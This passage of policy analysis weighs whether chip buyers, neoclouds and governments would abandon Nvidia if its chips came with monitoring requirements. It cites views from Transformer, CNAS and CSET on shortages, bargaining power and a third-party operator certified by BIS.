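Most buyers probably won't switch away from Nvidia soon. Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei remained far behind its American competitors in quality and scale, and a neocloud whose tenants want Nvidia GPUs cannot easily offer them other chips. CNAS (2026) argues that chip shortages make it more urgent to keep chips from unauthorized users. Shortages also weaken a buyer's bargaining position, since another customer may accept the monitoring to get the chips.

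Governments that build their own data centers are more likely to leave Nvidia. They care more about independence, can accept slower chips for some work, and may be planning purchases for the next ten years. CSET's proposal for a third-party operator might reassure a company that doesn't want to share data with Nvidia, but it would be less reassuring to a government that distrusts Washington, because BIS would certify the operator.
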